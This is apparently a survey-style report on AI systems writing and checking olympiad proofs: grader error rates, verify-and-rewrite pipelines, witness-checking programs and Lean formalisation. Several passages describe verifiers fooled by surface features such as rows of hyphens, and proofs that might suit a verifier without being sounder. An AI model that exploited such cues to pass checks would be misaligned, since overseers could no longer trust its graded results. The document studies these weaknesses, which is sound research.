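Even a perfect grader would have an average error of 3.9%, because the four grades are coarser than the human marks. The best model's average error of 18.4% is about 1.3 points out of 7. These figures describe models from 2025, and they don't measure how often a model accepts an unsound proof, because confusing "correct" with "almost correct" also counts as a mistake.

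The same team's automatic grader, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and given a reference solution and grading guidelines, looks much better. Its average scores for 14 models had correlations with the human averages of 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. But each average covers 30 problems, so a grader can rank models well even if its marks for individual proofs are unreliable, because marks that are too high can offset marks that are too low.

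One of its mistakes involves positive numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *t*. The solution had two correct inequalities:

$$x+y+z+t\ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt},\qquad 2(x+y+z+t)\ge xyzt.$$

From these it concluded that

$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\ge xyzt.$$

This doesn't follow, because one quantity can be at least as large as two others regardless of which of those two is larger. For *x* = 81 and *y* = *z* = *t* = 1, both original inequalities hold, but the conclusion becomes 24 ≥ 81. The grader missed the error even though it had a reference solution and instructions to watch for solutions that "pretend" to be correct.

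The grader also made the opposite mistake, marking a largely correct geometry solution entirely wrong when a human had given it 6 out of 7. The solution used a method that wasn't in the guidelines, and its main lemma left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The lemma is easy to prove with that condition.

Newer graders are more accurate. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 alone came within one point of the human-reviewed total, out of 168, for each of three models on the 2026 USAMO. It had detailed marking schemes and could run code to check calculations. The team had rewritten most of the schemes by hand, and found that small wording problems often misled the judges. The human reviewers could read the judges' explanations while deciding the final marks, so the two sets of marks weren't fully independent.

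### Judging a proof by its appearance

A verifier's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave the same small Qwen model three sets of instructions and took the majority of five judgments. (This is not the Mahdavi who led *Brains vs. Bytes*.) They tested it on 204 human-graded proofs from 2025 contests and on solutions to 19 hard problems with short answers.

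The short-answer problems had equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A solution with a wrong answer can't be sound, so a good verifier should reject it. If a verifier ignored the mathematics, about half of the solutions it accepted would have right answers.

| Instructions | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
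| General-purpose | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% |
| From the Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | nearly 100% | 60.4% |
| From a Gemini-based IMO system | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% |

With the general-purpose instructions, the verifier accepted about 4.5 incorrect proofs for every correct one. Switching to the IMO system's instructions, without retraining, brought this ratio below one. On the same proofs, false accepts fell by 86%, while the false-reject rate rose from 0.1% to 12.9%.

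The last row shows the verifier after training on human verdicts. It became much better at rejecting incorrect proofs, but about 37% of the short-answer solutions it accepted still had the wrong answer, hardly fewer than before. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it mostly learned to recognise bad proof style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics more closely.

On some tests, a grader can score well using surface features of the text. One simple rule calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". For other problems, it calls the proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. This rule got 65.1% of the verdicts right on the Open Proof Corpus's test set, beating GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use rows of hyphens to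 separate sections. A simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75.3%, over five points better than Claude Sonnet 4.

A verifier's accuracy on such a set can therefore overstate how well it checks arguments. *Beyond Benchmarks* reduces this risk by having a model rewrite every proof in a standard format before the judges see it. This removes clues such as hyphens but would not change how a missing justification looks.

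A verifier can also reach the right verdict by objecting to the wrong step. Mahdavi and colleagues mention Hard2Verify, a dataset by Pandit and colleagues that tests verdicts on individual steps because of problems like this. Mahdavi and colleagues also had the verifier judge a proof one step at a time, but this didn't improve its verdicts on whole proofs.

Averaging the scores of different verifiers also did not generally beat the best single verifier at choosing among eight proofs. A second verifier did help in the Nemotron audit, which accepted a proof only if every verifier accepted it. Under that rule, one verifier that finds a real error is enough to reject the proof, whereas in an average, a lenient verifier's high score can offset a strict one's low score.

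### Do models favour their own proofs?

If a model tends to miss the errors that it makes, it should be too generous to its own proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites other research that found such a preference in model judges, but its own results give little sign of it. The table shows the 2026 USAMO scores of three models after human review, and the scores each of them gave when judging alone:

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
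|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Claude and Gemini both overrated Claude's proofs more than Gemini's. Claude overrated its own proofs by 11.9 points and Gemini's by 6.0, but this gap isn't clear evidence of favouritism. Claude's proofs had lost more marks to begin with, so a lenient judge could overrate them by more.

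A fairer comparison is the share of lost marks that each judge restored. Claude restored 22% of the marks lost by its own proofs and 23% of those lost by Gemini's. Gemini restored 44% for its own proofs and 36% for Claude's, which could reflect a slight preference for its own work, but the totals come from only six problems. The choice of judge mattered much more, since GPT-5.4 restored almost no marks to any model's proofs.

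A high pass rate when a model reviews its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the model doesn't favour its own answers. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, had GPT models attempt 200 conjectures from recent research papers, then had a new copy of the same model review each proof or counterexample. The reviews passed 84% of the 125 submissions, including all 17 from the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra Pro. No expert checked those 17, so the study can't show whether they are all correct or the reviewing copy missed errors that the first copy had also missed.

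### Is combinatorics harder to check?

The error rates in the Nemotron audit and the IMO-GradingBench and USAMO figures all combine subjects, so they don't show whether verifiers miss more errors in combinatorics than in algebra. Accuracy by subject wouldn't be enough to answer this, because a verifier that called every geometry proof incorrect would score well wherever most geometry proofs are wrong. A useful comparison would need separate false-accept and false-reject rates for each subject, on proofs of similar difficulty.

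ComBench comes closest because all its problems are in combinatorics, although its judge had marking schemes. The judge did worse on proofs from stronger models. People checked 50 of its marks and accepted 45, including 16 of the 20 for the four best models and 29 of the 30 for the other six. The numbers are small, but this difference would be expected if weak proofs mostly fail in obvious ways and strong ones have subtler gaps.

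The check by Zhang and colleagues doesn't give a false-accept rate, because they don't report how many of the 50 proofs were incorrect or whether the disputed marks were too high or too low. With one clear error in 50, the true rate of clear errors could plausibly be as high as 10%.

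## Does repeated checking and rewriting repair unsound proofs?

Repeated checking and rewriting repairs many unsound proofs. With it, some models went from less than half the marks on the 2025 IMO to solving five of the six problems. It has worked less well when a proof argues for the wrong conclusion. Three different check-and-rewrite loops failed on Matilda's tiling problem, and at least two of them ended with an argument for the wrong answer, 4048 tiles.

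### From first draft to accepted proof

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a generate-verify-refine loop in which one model does every job:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions tell it not to guess, and to give only partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
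3. With new instructions, the model acts as a verifier. It checks each step and lists the faults in a "bug report", but it must not try to fix them.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes any faults that aren't real.
5. The model rewrites the solution in response to the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

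Some of the benefit comes from extra thinking time rather than from criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 lets it use up to 32,768 more before any verifier has read the proof.

The verifier sorts faults into justification gaps and critical errors. In the UKMT problem about ten L-shapes, many candidates assumed without proof that the pieces nest. The verifier should call this a justification gap, assume for now that the pieces do nest, and check the rest of the count. The rest is correct, so the report lists only this gap, which the model can fill by adding the argument about placing the largest piece first.

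A critical error is a false statement or a logical fallacy. When the verifier finds one, it stops checking anything that depends on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as other cases.

The verifier sometimes objects to a correct step. The model's instructions encourage it to reword the passage even when it disagrees with the objection, so that the step is less likely to be misread.

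### Three loops and one unsolved problem

Three systems with different stopping rules solved the same five problems from the 2025 IMO:

| System | First drafts | Accepts a proof after | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's pipeline | 1 per run | 5 clean checks | Problems 1–5 | Problem 6 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 64 | 64 clean checks | Problems 1–5 | Problem 6 |
| SU-01 | 1 per run, up to 10 runs | 5 clean checks in a row | Problems 1–5 | Problem 6 |

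Huang and Yang got this result with each of three models. When MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The two methods didn't use equal compute, though. Huang and Yang repeated the whole loop until they had a correct solution, and they don't say how many runs that took. In their first experiments, they gave Gemini a general hint, such as to try induction, for Problems 1 and 2. Gemini later solved both without hints, using more compute.

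MathArena's test is better evidence because outsiders ran it. They used the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, an undergraduate contest held after the code's release. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop. The higher score would have placed it third among 434 contestants.

DeepSeekMath-V2 searches more widely. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each later round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and rewrites each one eight times, using a different check each time and favouring checks that report a fault. Each round therefore adds 512 proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

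Mathematical experts marked the results. Shao and colleagues report that, besides the five IMO problems, the system fully solved four of the six problems on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and partially solved another. On the 2024 Putnam, it solved 11 of 12 problems and made only minor errors on the other.

Shao and colleagues also tested rewriting without the large search, on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The average proof score rose substantially as they raised the limit on rewrites from zero to seven. However, their own verifier assigned the scores, so some of the improvement could come from proofs that suited the verifier better without being sounder.

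SU-01 is much smaller, with 30 billion parameters, and follows Huang and Yang's procedure. A run ends early after ten failed checks in a row, and it can have at most 30 cycles of checking and rewriting. Li and colleagues report its marks on two contests:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, no loop | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| IMO 2025, with loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
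| USAMO 2026, no loop | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| USAMO 2026, with loop | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

An automatic grader marked the solutions produced without the loop. Three olympiad gold medallists marked those produced with it, and only the lowest of their three marks counted, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the gains.

The two score increases from 6 to 7 look like ordinary repairs. The increases from 0 or 1 to 7 are harder to interpret because the loop could restart up to ten times. A new draft may have had the right idea from the start, in which case the loop mainly served to identify that draft.

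Checking takes up a large share of the compute. On the USAMO, SU-01's first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens, its rewrites 83,000 and its checks 28,700. Five clean checks of median length use about 143,500 tokens, more than a typical first draft.

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia has the same three roles, which *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls generator, verifier and reviser. It is now used on research problems rather than olympiad problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), in a study of 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, it solved four open ones on its own. It also attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions.

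### Why rewriting didn't save the 4048-tile proofs

The loops' failed solutions to the tiling problem contain errors that a verifier could identify. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Huang and Yang's pipeline produced an invalid proof that every tile lies either entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right. This is false because, in the five-tile arrangement on the 4 × 4 grid, the central 2 × 2 tile is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

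SU-01 made a different mistake. Its solution starts with the false claim that reordering the columns to put the uncovered squares on the diagonal doesn't change the number of tiles. Three correct lemmas then show that the diagonal arrangement needs 4048 tiles, so a verifier that accepts the opening step will find nothing wrong in the rest.

Even if the model had found either error, it could not have repaired these arguments, because the minimum is 2112, not 4048. It would have had to abandon its answer, find a much better tiling and prove a new lower bound.

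SU-01's other failure was Problem 2 of the 2026 USAMO, where Li and colleagues say it left gaps in an argument about a strategy. They conclude that the model does best when it can translate a problem into a rigid formal system, such as coordinates, and worse when it has to preserve a combinatorial structure. This conclusion fits the model's solutions to the two contests but rests on only two failures.

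### The Nemotron search

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives the most detailed account of a checking and rewriting loop. In the first round, the released, RL and SFT versions of Nemotron each write 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, 384 in total. The RL and SFT versions then check every proof, and a proof passes only if all 16 of their judgments are favourable.

If no proof passes, the system ranks everything written so far by average score. It takes up to 16 of the best proofs and attaches up to eight critiques to each. All three versions receive each proof with its critiques and write four rewrites apiece, which adds 192 proofs. The old proofs stay in the pool, so a bad rewrite doesn't replace a better original. The search can last eight rounds, including the first.

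When one version of Nemotron writes a proof that the panel accepts, that version stops writing and the others continue to the end of the round, so there can be up to three finalists. Each version marks every finalist 16 times on the 0–7 scale, and the system submits the proof with the highest average over the 48 marks. If the panel has accepted no proofs, the system submits the top-ranked proof in the pool.

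The team ran this system on its 30 development problems, worth 210 points. It also ran each version of Nemotron alone, with the same version writing, judging and rewriting the proofs. A jury of three outside models gave the marks. The table counts only problems with an accepted proof, except in the last row, and gives the number of those problems in brackets:

| After round | Released model | RL | SFT | All three |
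|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 3 | 93 (15) | 109 (16) | 112 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, with top-ranked proofs for the rest | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

The combined system scored eight points higher than the RL version, but it used more compute to write proofs. Over eight rounds, it could write up to 1,728 proofs per problem, compared with 1,024 for a single version. The checking also differed, with a single version judging each proof up to 64 times. Because the full system was expensive to rerun, the team tested most of its design choices on single versions and didn't compare the two with equal compute. It is therefore unclear how much of the eight-point lead came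 from combining models.

### How much of the gain was repair?

Rewriting was probably less effective than the second-round jump from 91 to 160 points makes it look. In the team's test of extra attempts, the top-ranked first-round proofs for all 30 problems, accepted or not, already scored 158 points. After all eight rounds, the corresponding total was 188.

Rewriting therefore raised the total for the best available proofs by about 30 points, while the total for accepted proofs rose by 76. The accepted total rose more because the strict panel rejected many good proofs at first and could accept them once they were rewritten more clearly. Rewriting may not account for all 30 points, because the team chose the first-round proofs using only the RL version's judgments and the final ones by a more thorough method.

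More sampling alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Doubling the RL version's first-round attempts added only four points. But the later rounds produced many more proofs than the doubling did, so the comparison isn't exact.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence of repair. The team wanted to save compute by judging each first-round proof only three times and rewriting the top 32. To test this, they took problems where the normal loop had accepted a proof in a later round and traced each of those proofs back to its first-round draft. The compute-saving method would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases.

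Human experts graded the 14 finished proofs that would have been lost this way. Thirteen were fully correct, and the other was for a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions. So the loop can turn a draft that looks unpromising into a valid proof. The experiment doesn't show what was wrong with those drafts, or how much of their original argument remained in the final proofs.

Three other changes didn't improve the final result:

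- **Sharing lessons between proofs:** The team took 51 problems that the released model hadn't solved in its first round, and ran nine or more rounds of rewriting. The normal method ended with accepted proofs for 44, compared with 42 when each rewrite also came with lessons from other attempts.
- **Avoiding proofs with zeros:** Choosing proofs with the fewest scores of 0, instead of the best average, also led to 44.
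- **Combining four different proofs:** On 47 problems, one round of rewriting a single proof produced 22 accepted solutions. Asking the model to combine the useful parts of four proofs also produced 22, and 21 of the problems were the same.

The last result suggests that the other drafts usually didn't contain the missing idea. Neither method solved 24 of the 47 problems, although each had only one round.

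Later rounds can also make things worse. In the main test, the panel accepted only one additional proof after round three. This proof raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 24 to 25 in round six, but the score stayed at 167, so it must have earned 0. The only accepted proof that earned 0 was the one with the invalid column permutation.

### Thirty points at the 2026 IMO

The Nemotron system took part officially in the 2026 IMO, where it scored 30 out of 42. It worked only in ordinary language, without programs, a formal prover or internet access.

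| Problem | Official mark | Round that produced the proof | Tokens used by then | Tokens used in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million |

Three of the four solved problems needed no rewriting. Problem 2, a geometry problem, was the only one on which a rewritten proof earned full marks. The gold cutoff was 29 points, so the system would have missed gold if it had submitted a first-round proof of Problem 2 that earned fewer than 6.

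The system found all four correct proofs within 76 minutes, and by 100 minutes it had also found the other two proofs it submitted. The panel didn't accept a proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6, so those searches continued until the end of the 4.5-hour session. On Problem 3, the system used more than 500 million further tokens without producing a proof that it ranked higher than one from the first round.

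The system's verifiers and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, which implies that they gave the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 a combined score of about 4 instead of 2. The team attributes this to a blind spot that the models share. The blind spot was fairly small here, since the verifiers gave both proofs low scores and the strict panel rejected them.

The team let the search continue after the contest. Almost four hours later, in the eighth round, it found a better proof of Problem 6, after using another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours. The panel didn't accept this proof either. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave it an unofficial 4 out of 7, which would bring the unofficial total to 33. The result on Problem 3 didn't improve.

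### What Problems 3 and 6 required

Problem 3 is a combinatorial game about a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most *n* points on it, and then Xiang marks at most *n* others. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The task is to find the greatest total length that Liu can guarantee. The answer is

$$\frac{2^n}{2^{n+1}-1},$$

which Liu can get by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2^*n*.

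The proof also needs a strategy for Xiang that stops Liu from getting more. Chen describes a common approach that fails. Xiang repeatedly looks at the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts it so that one part equals the second longest. Each cut creates a pair of equal pieces. The players get one each, so Xiang can ignore that pair from then on.

Suppose *n* = 4 and the stick has length 31, so Xiang must keep Liu's lead to at most 1. In Chen's counterexample, Liu's pieces have lengths 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. Xiang has two options at each of four cuts, and all 16 combinations leave Liu ahead by at least 1.01.

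Xiang can do much better by comparing groups of pieces. The pieces of 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 6.43, only 0.01 more than the piece of 6.42. Two cuts turn these three pieces into two pairs of equal pieces, with 0.01 left over. Xiang then halves the other two pieces, so Liu leads by only 0.01.

This works in general because Liu's *n* + 1 pieces have 2^(*n*+1) subsets, counting the empty one. If the stick has length 1, the subsets' total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two of them must differ by at most 1/(2^(*n*+1) − 1). A verifier could use Chen's example to refute the first strategy, but changing a detail wouldn't repair it, because the writer would need the idea of comparing groups of pieces.

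Problem 6 is a number theory problem. A sequence starts with any integer greater than 1, and each new term is the smallest larger integer that shares a factor greater than 1 with each earlier term. The task is to prove that, for some positive integers *T* and *L*, moving *T* places along the sequence always adds *L*.

If the first term is 15, the sequence begins 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. It consists of every integer from 15 onwards that is divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so moving eight places along always adds 30. The general proof has to show that only finitely many primes matter.

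A valid proof has to use the order of the integers, so it can't ignore the sizes of the numbers and treat each term only as a set of primes. Chen reports that some of the IMO's own coordinators tried to prove a simplified version like this, which turned out to be false. In Chen's solution, if a term has a very large prime factor, one can remove that prime and multiply by a small one until the result is an earlier term of the sequence. That earlier term already imposes every condition that the larger one would.

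*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* doesn't describe the errors in the system's proofs of these problems. Each proof got a mark of 1, which suggests that it was missing much more than a detail, but the marks don't show whether the system fell into either of these traps. The later mark of 4 for Problem 6 is also hard to interpret, since IMO markers rarely give a 4.

### Which faults survive revision?

These results broadly support the view that revision can often repair broken steps but tends not to supply missing ideas. SU-01's score increases from 6 to 7 look like repairs of broken steps, as does some of the improvement in Nemotron's second round.

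Wrong targets also tend to survive, as in the 4048-tile proofs, and so do errors that the verifier shares, such as Nemotron's column permutation.

The evidence for this division is mostly indirect, because none of these studies classified the faults in a set of proofs, ran the loop, and counted how many of each kind remained. Much of the evidence about wrong targets also comes from one tiling problem, so the three loops' failures on it are not independent cases.

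Some results show the division isn't strict. SU-01 went from 0 to 7 points on two USAMO problems, and Nemotron's proof of Problem 6 improved from 1 point to an unofficial 4 after many rounds. A loop that also explores new approaches can sometimes find an idea missing from its first drafts.

ComBench would be a good place to measure this because Zhang and colleagues have sorted its failures by type. Most of the failures came from missing ideas or wrong targets, so most would remain if revision mainly repairs broken steps. The test would need a control that spends the same compute on fresh attempts, since a new draft can succeed without repairing the old one.

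## What do executable checks and formal proof add?

All three versions of Nemotron missed the same invalid column permutation, so asking them again didn't help. A program that mechanically checks a witness or a proof doesn't share that weakness. But it can only check what someone has written in an exact form, which may be less than the problem requires.

### Running a witness through a program

Half of ComBench's problems require a witness. For these, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the checking programs in Python, used a model to help audit the programs, and then reviewed them by hand. Each program also had to accept a known correct witness.

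The cable-car problem from the 2020 IMO shows what such a program does. ComBench sets *n* to 33, which gives 1089 stations, and each of the two companies must run 1056 cars without both linking the same two stations. A model submits two sets of pairs, in which (1,2) means a car from station 1 to station 2. The program then takes four steps:

1. It confirms that there are two sets of 1056 pairs of whole numbers.
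2. It checks that every car goes up, that no two cars of a company share a start or a finish, and that a car that starts higher also finishes higher.
3. It follows each company's cars from station to station and lists every pair of stations they link.
4. It rejects the witness if any pair is on both lists.

A witness that passes is a genuine example, however poor the accompanying explanation, unless the program has a bug.

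The table shows how some of the models did on these 50 problems, with four attempts at each:

| Model | Score before the witness check | Score after it | Witnesses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 68.4% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 64.5% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.3% | 63.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1% | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.9% | 22.7% | 40.5% |

The last column is lower because a failed witness reduces a proof's mark from 7 to 6 or from 6 to 1. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule after reading proofs that had high marks but failed witnesses. These proofs often claimed that an object existed without fully specifying it, as GPT-5.5 did with its zig-zag. The rule is lenient towards a proof the model judge gave 7, which loses only one point even if its construction doesn't work.

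The three best models each passed 150 of 200 checks, although their proof scores differ by up to six points. Finding a good witness can be much easier than proving that no better one exists, which may explain why Qwen3.6-35B produced valid witnesses far more often than expected from its proof score.

A correct construction can fail the check. The cable-car program accepts only Python sets, so it would reject a correct answer written as two lists. A response with no witness, or with two, fails before the program runs. The pass rates count these failures together with mathematical ones, so at most a quarter of the best models' constructions were wrong.

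### What the program leaves open

The cable-car program confirms that 1056 cars per company can avoid a shared link. The problem also requires a proof that 1057 cars can't. Each company has at most one car leaving and one arriving at any station, so its cars join the stations into chains. If a station without cars counts as a chain, each car reduces the number of chains by one, so 1057 cars leave 1089 − 1057 = 32 chains. One of the first company's chains must contain at least 35 stations. The second company also has only 32 chains, so two of those 35 stations lie on the same second-company chain, and both companies link them.

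A program can't replace this argument by trying every arrangement, because there are far too many, and in other problems there are infinitely many. For the 2020 USAMO problem about matching pairs of integers, ComBench's program checks a list of ten pairs with 17 matches, but no search could check every other list of ten pairs.

Passing the check for one value of *n* doesn't show that a construction works in general either. For example, in the uphill-path problem, deleting one cell from each 2 × 2 block works on the 3 × 3 board but not on any larger one. ComBench therefore leaves both the bound and the general case to its model judge.

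### What Lean checks

Lean can check a proof once somebody has written the statement and the proof in Lean. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's rules of logic, earlier results or stated assumptions. The kernel applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took.

In mathlib, one standard way to prove that two finite sets have the same size is to define a function from the first to the second and prove that it is a bijection. The writer doesn't have to prove that the function is well defined, because a Lean function always gives exactly one output for each input.

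The map from the earlier section on bijections sends both of the paths NE and EN to NE. A proof that different inputs have different outputs would have to show that NE and EN are the same path, because they have the same output. They are different paths, so no such proof exists, and more computation can't produce one. A model can still write "this is clearly a bijection" in a comment, but comments don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof.

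### A counting argument written out in full

Making a combinatorial argument this explicit can take a lot of work. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) does it for a method that bounds how often a pattern can occur in a large graph. The simplest example is Mantel's theorem, which implies that at most about half of the pairs of vertices in a large triangle-free graph can be edges. A graph reaches this proportion if its vertices are split into two equal groups and each vertex is joined to every vertex in the other group. Proving the bound is harder because the proof has to cover every triangle-free graph.

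Three vertices chosen at random have zero, one or two edges among them with probabilities *d*₀, *d*₁ and *d*₂. These probabilities add up to 1 because three edges would form a triangle, and the graph has none. The share of vertex pairs joined by an edge is *d*₁/3 + 2*d*₂/3.

The proof also needs an inequality. For any vertex *v*, let *a* be the share of other vertices joined to *v* and *b* the share not joined to it. Then (*b* − *a*)² can't be negative. Averaging over *v* in a very large graph gives

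$$d_0-\tfrac13 d_1-\tfrac13 d_2\ge 0.$$

Two random vertices are both unjoined to *v* with probability *b*², both joined to it with probability *a*², and split, with exactly one joined, with probability 2*ab*. Three vertices with no edges among them therefore contribute 1 to the average. If there is one edge, *v* is the isolated vertex a third of the time, which contributes 1, and an end of the edge otherwise, which contributes −1, so the average is −1/3. If there are two edges, *v* is the middle vertex a third of the time, and the average is again −1/3.

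Adding half of this inequality's left-hand side, and another *d*₁/3, to the share of edges gives

$$\tfrac13 d_1+\tfrac23 d_2\;\le\;\tfrac13 d_1+\tfrac23 d_2+\tfrac12\left(d_0-\tfrac13 d_1-\tfrac13 d_2\right)+\tfrac13 d_1=\tfrac12(d_0+d_1+d_2)=\tfrac12.$$

For harder problems, optimisation software searches for suitable squares and multipliers and outputs them as a certificate. One such problem is finding the maximum density of five-vertex cycles in large triangle-free graphs, which is 24/625. The tables behind that proof have thousands of entries, too many to check by hand. Lean checks every fact that the proof uses, so a wrong certificate makes the proof fail. In the small example, changing the multiplier from 1/2 to 1/4 would leave *d*₂ with a coefficient of 7/12, and the bound of 1/2 would no longer follow.

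Jeong and colleagues verified seven upper bounds this way. For Mantel's theorem and the five-cycle problem, they also proved in Lean that constructions reach the bound.

Much of the work went into steps that a paper would skip. The formula for the share of edges, for instance, relies on a double count. Choosing three vertices and then two of those is equivalent to choosing two vertices directly, because every pair belongs to the same number of triples. Lean requires a proof of this equivalence, which a paper could just state.

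Symmetry needs similar care, because mathematicians often use one symbol for both a graph and the collection of all its relabelled copies, which are different kinds of object in Lean. Jeong and colleagues first defined the density of a pattern in a particular graph, then proved that relabelling either the pattern or the graph leaves the density unchanged.

The same requirement would stop the false argument about Matilda's tiles. To treat arrangements that differ only in column order as equivalent, the writer would have to prove that reordering columns never changes the number of tiles, but the 4 × 4 counterexample shows that it can.

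### Formal systems on combinatorics problems

Formal systems did badly on olympiad combinatorics at first. Google DeepMind's systems, including AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved neither combinatorics problem at the 2024 IMO.

A year later, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a stronger system from ByteDance. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a second turns it into a Lean outline of unproved lemmas. A third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, using Lean, Python and a search of mathlib. If it disproves a lemma, the second model revises the outline. If the third model can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system breaks it into smaller ones. A false lemma can therefore waste time, but it can't end up in the finished proof.

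The system solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems, but only 48% of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems stated in Lean. On both, it was allowed ten days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. An earlier version with 18 days per problem had solved 50.4% of PutnamBench and 39% of CombiBench, so the newer system improved much less on combinatorics.

The two test sets may differ in difficulty, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* warns of significant errors in CombiBench's Lean statements. Such errors can make a problem impossible to prove or much too easy, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 48%.

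The number of PutnamBench problems solved rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute, and a few solutions took about two days of searching to find.

On the 2025 IMO, with 20 chip-days per problem, the system solved five of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved Problem 2 in less than a minute. Problem 1, a combinatorial problem about covering points with lines, took 16.5 hours, longer than any of the others. The unsolved problem was again Problem 6, Matilda's tiling problem. Lean would reject an invalid proof that 4048 tiles are necessary, but it doesn't supply the tiling that uses only 2112.

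Formal systems have since done well on whole contests. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on Putnam 2025 within nine hours, using up to 40 chip-days per problem, and AxiomProver solved all 12. These results don't show whether combinatorics is still harder for these systems, because the Putnam has only a few combinatorics problems.

### A small model with help from Lean

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that K2-Horizon-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved all six 2026 IMO problems with feedback from Lean. The small model writes only the ordinary-language solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model translates each problem and its proposed answer into a Lean statement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash checks whether the statement matches the problem, and Leanstral 1.5, with 119 billion parameters, writes the Lean proof.

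If Lean rejects the proof, DeepSeek-V4-Flash classifies the fault as a code error or a mathematical error. Leanstral tries again after a code error. If the error is mathematical, the small model rewrites its solution using the failed proof and Lean's error message.

For example, a 2026 AIME problem asks how many functions from {1,...,6} onto itself return every element to itself when applied six times. K2-Horizon misread six as seven and concluded that only one function works. The Lean statement had six applications but gave the answer as 1, so it was false. Leanstral instead wrote a proof for seven applications, where the answer is 1, but the checker rejects any proof that changes the statement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified the failure as a mathematical error, and K2-Horizon's next solution gave the correct answer, 396.

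That solution counts permutations by their cycle lengths, which must all be 1, 2, 3 or 6. The final Lean proof doesn't use this count. Although Leanstral was instructed to follow the written solution, the proof simplifies the condition and then has Lean check all 720 permutations. It therefore confirms the answer but not the written argument. Lean would have accepted the same proof even if the written count had contained two errors that cancelled out.

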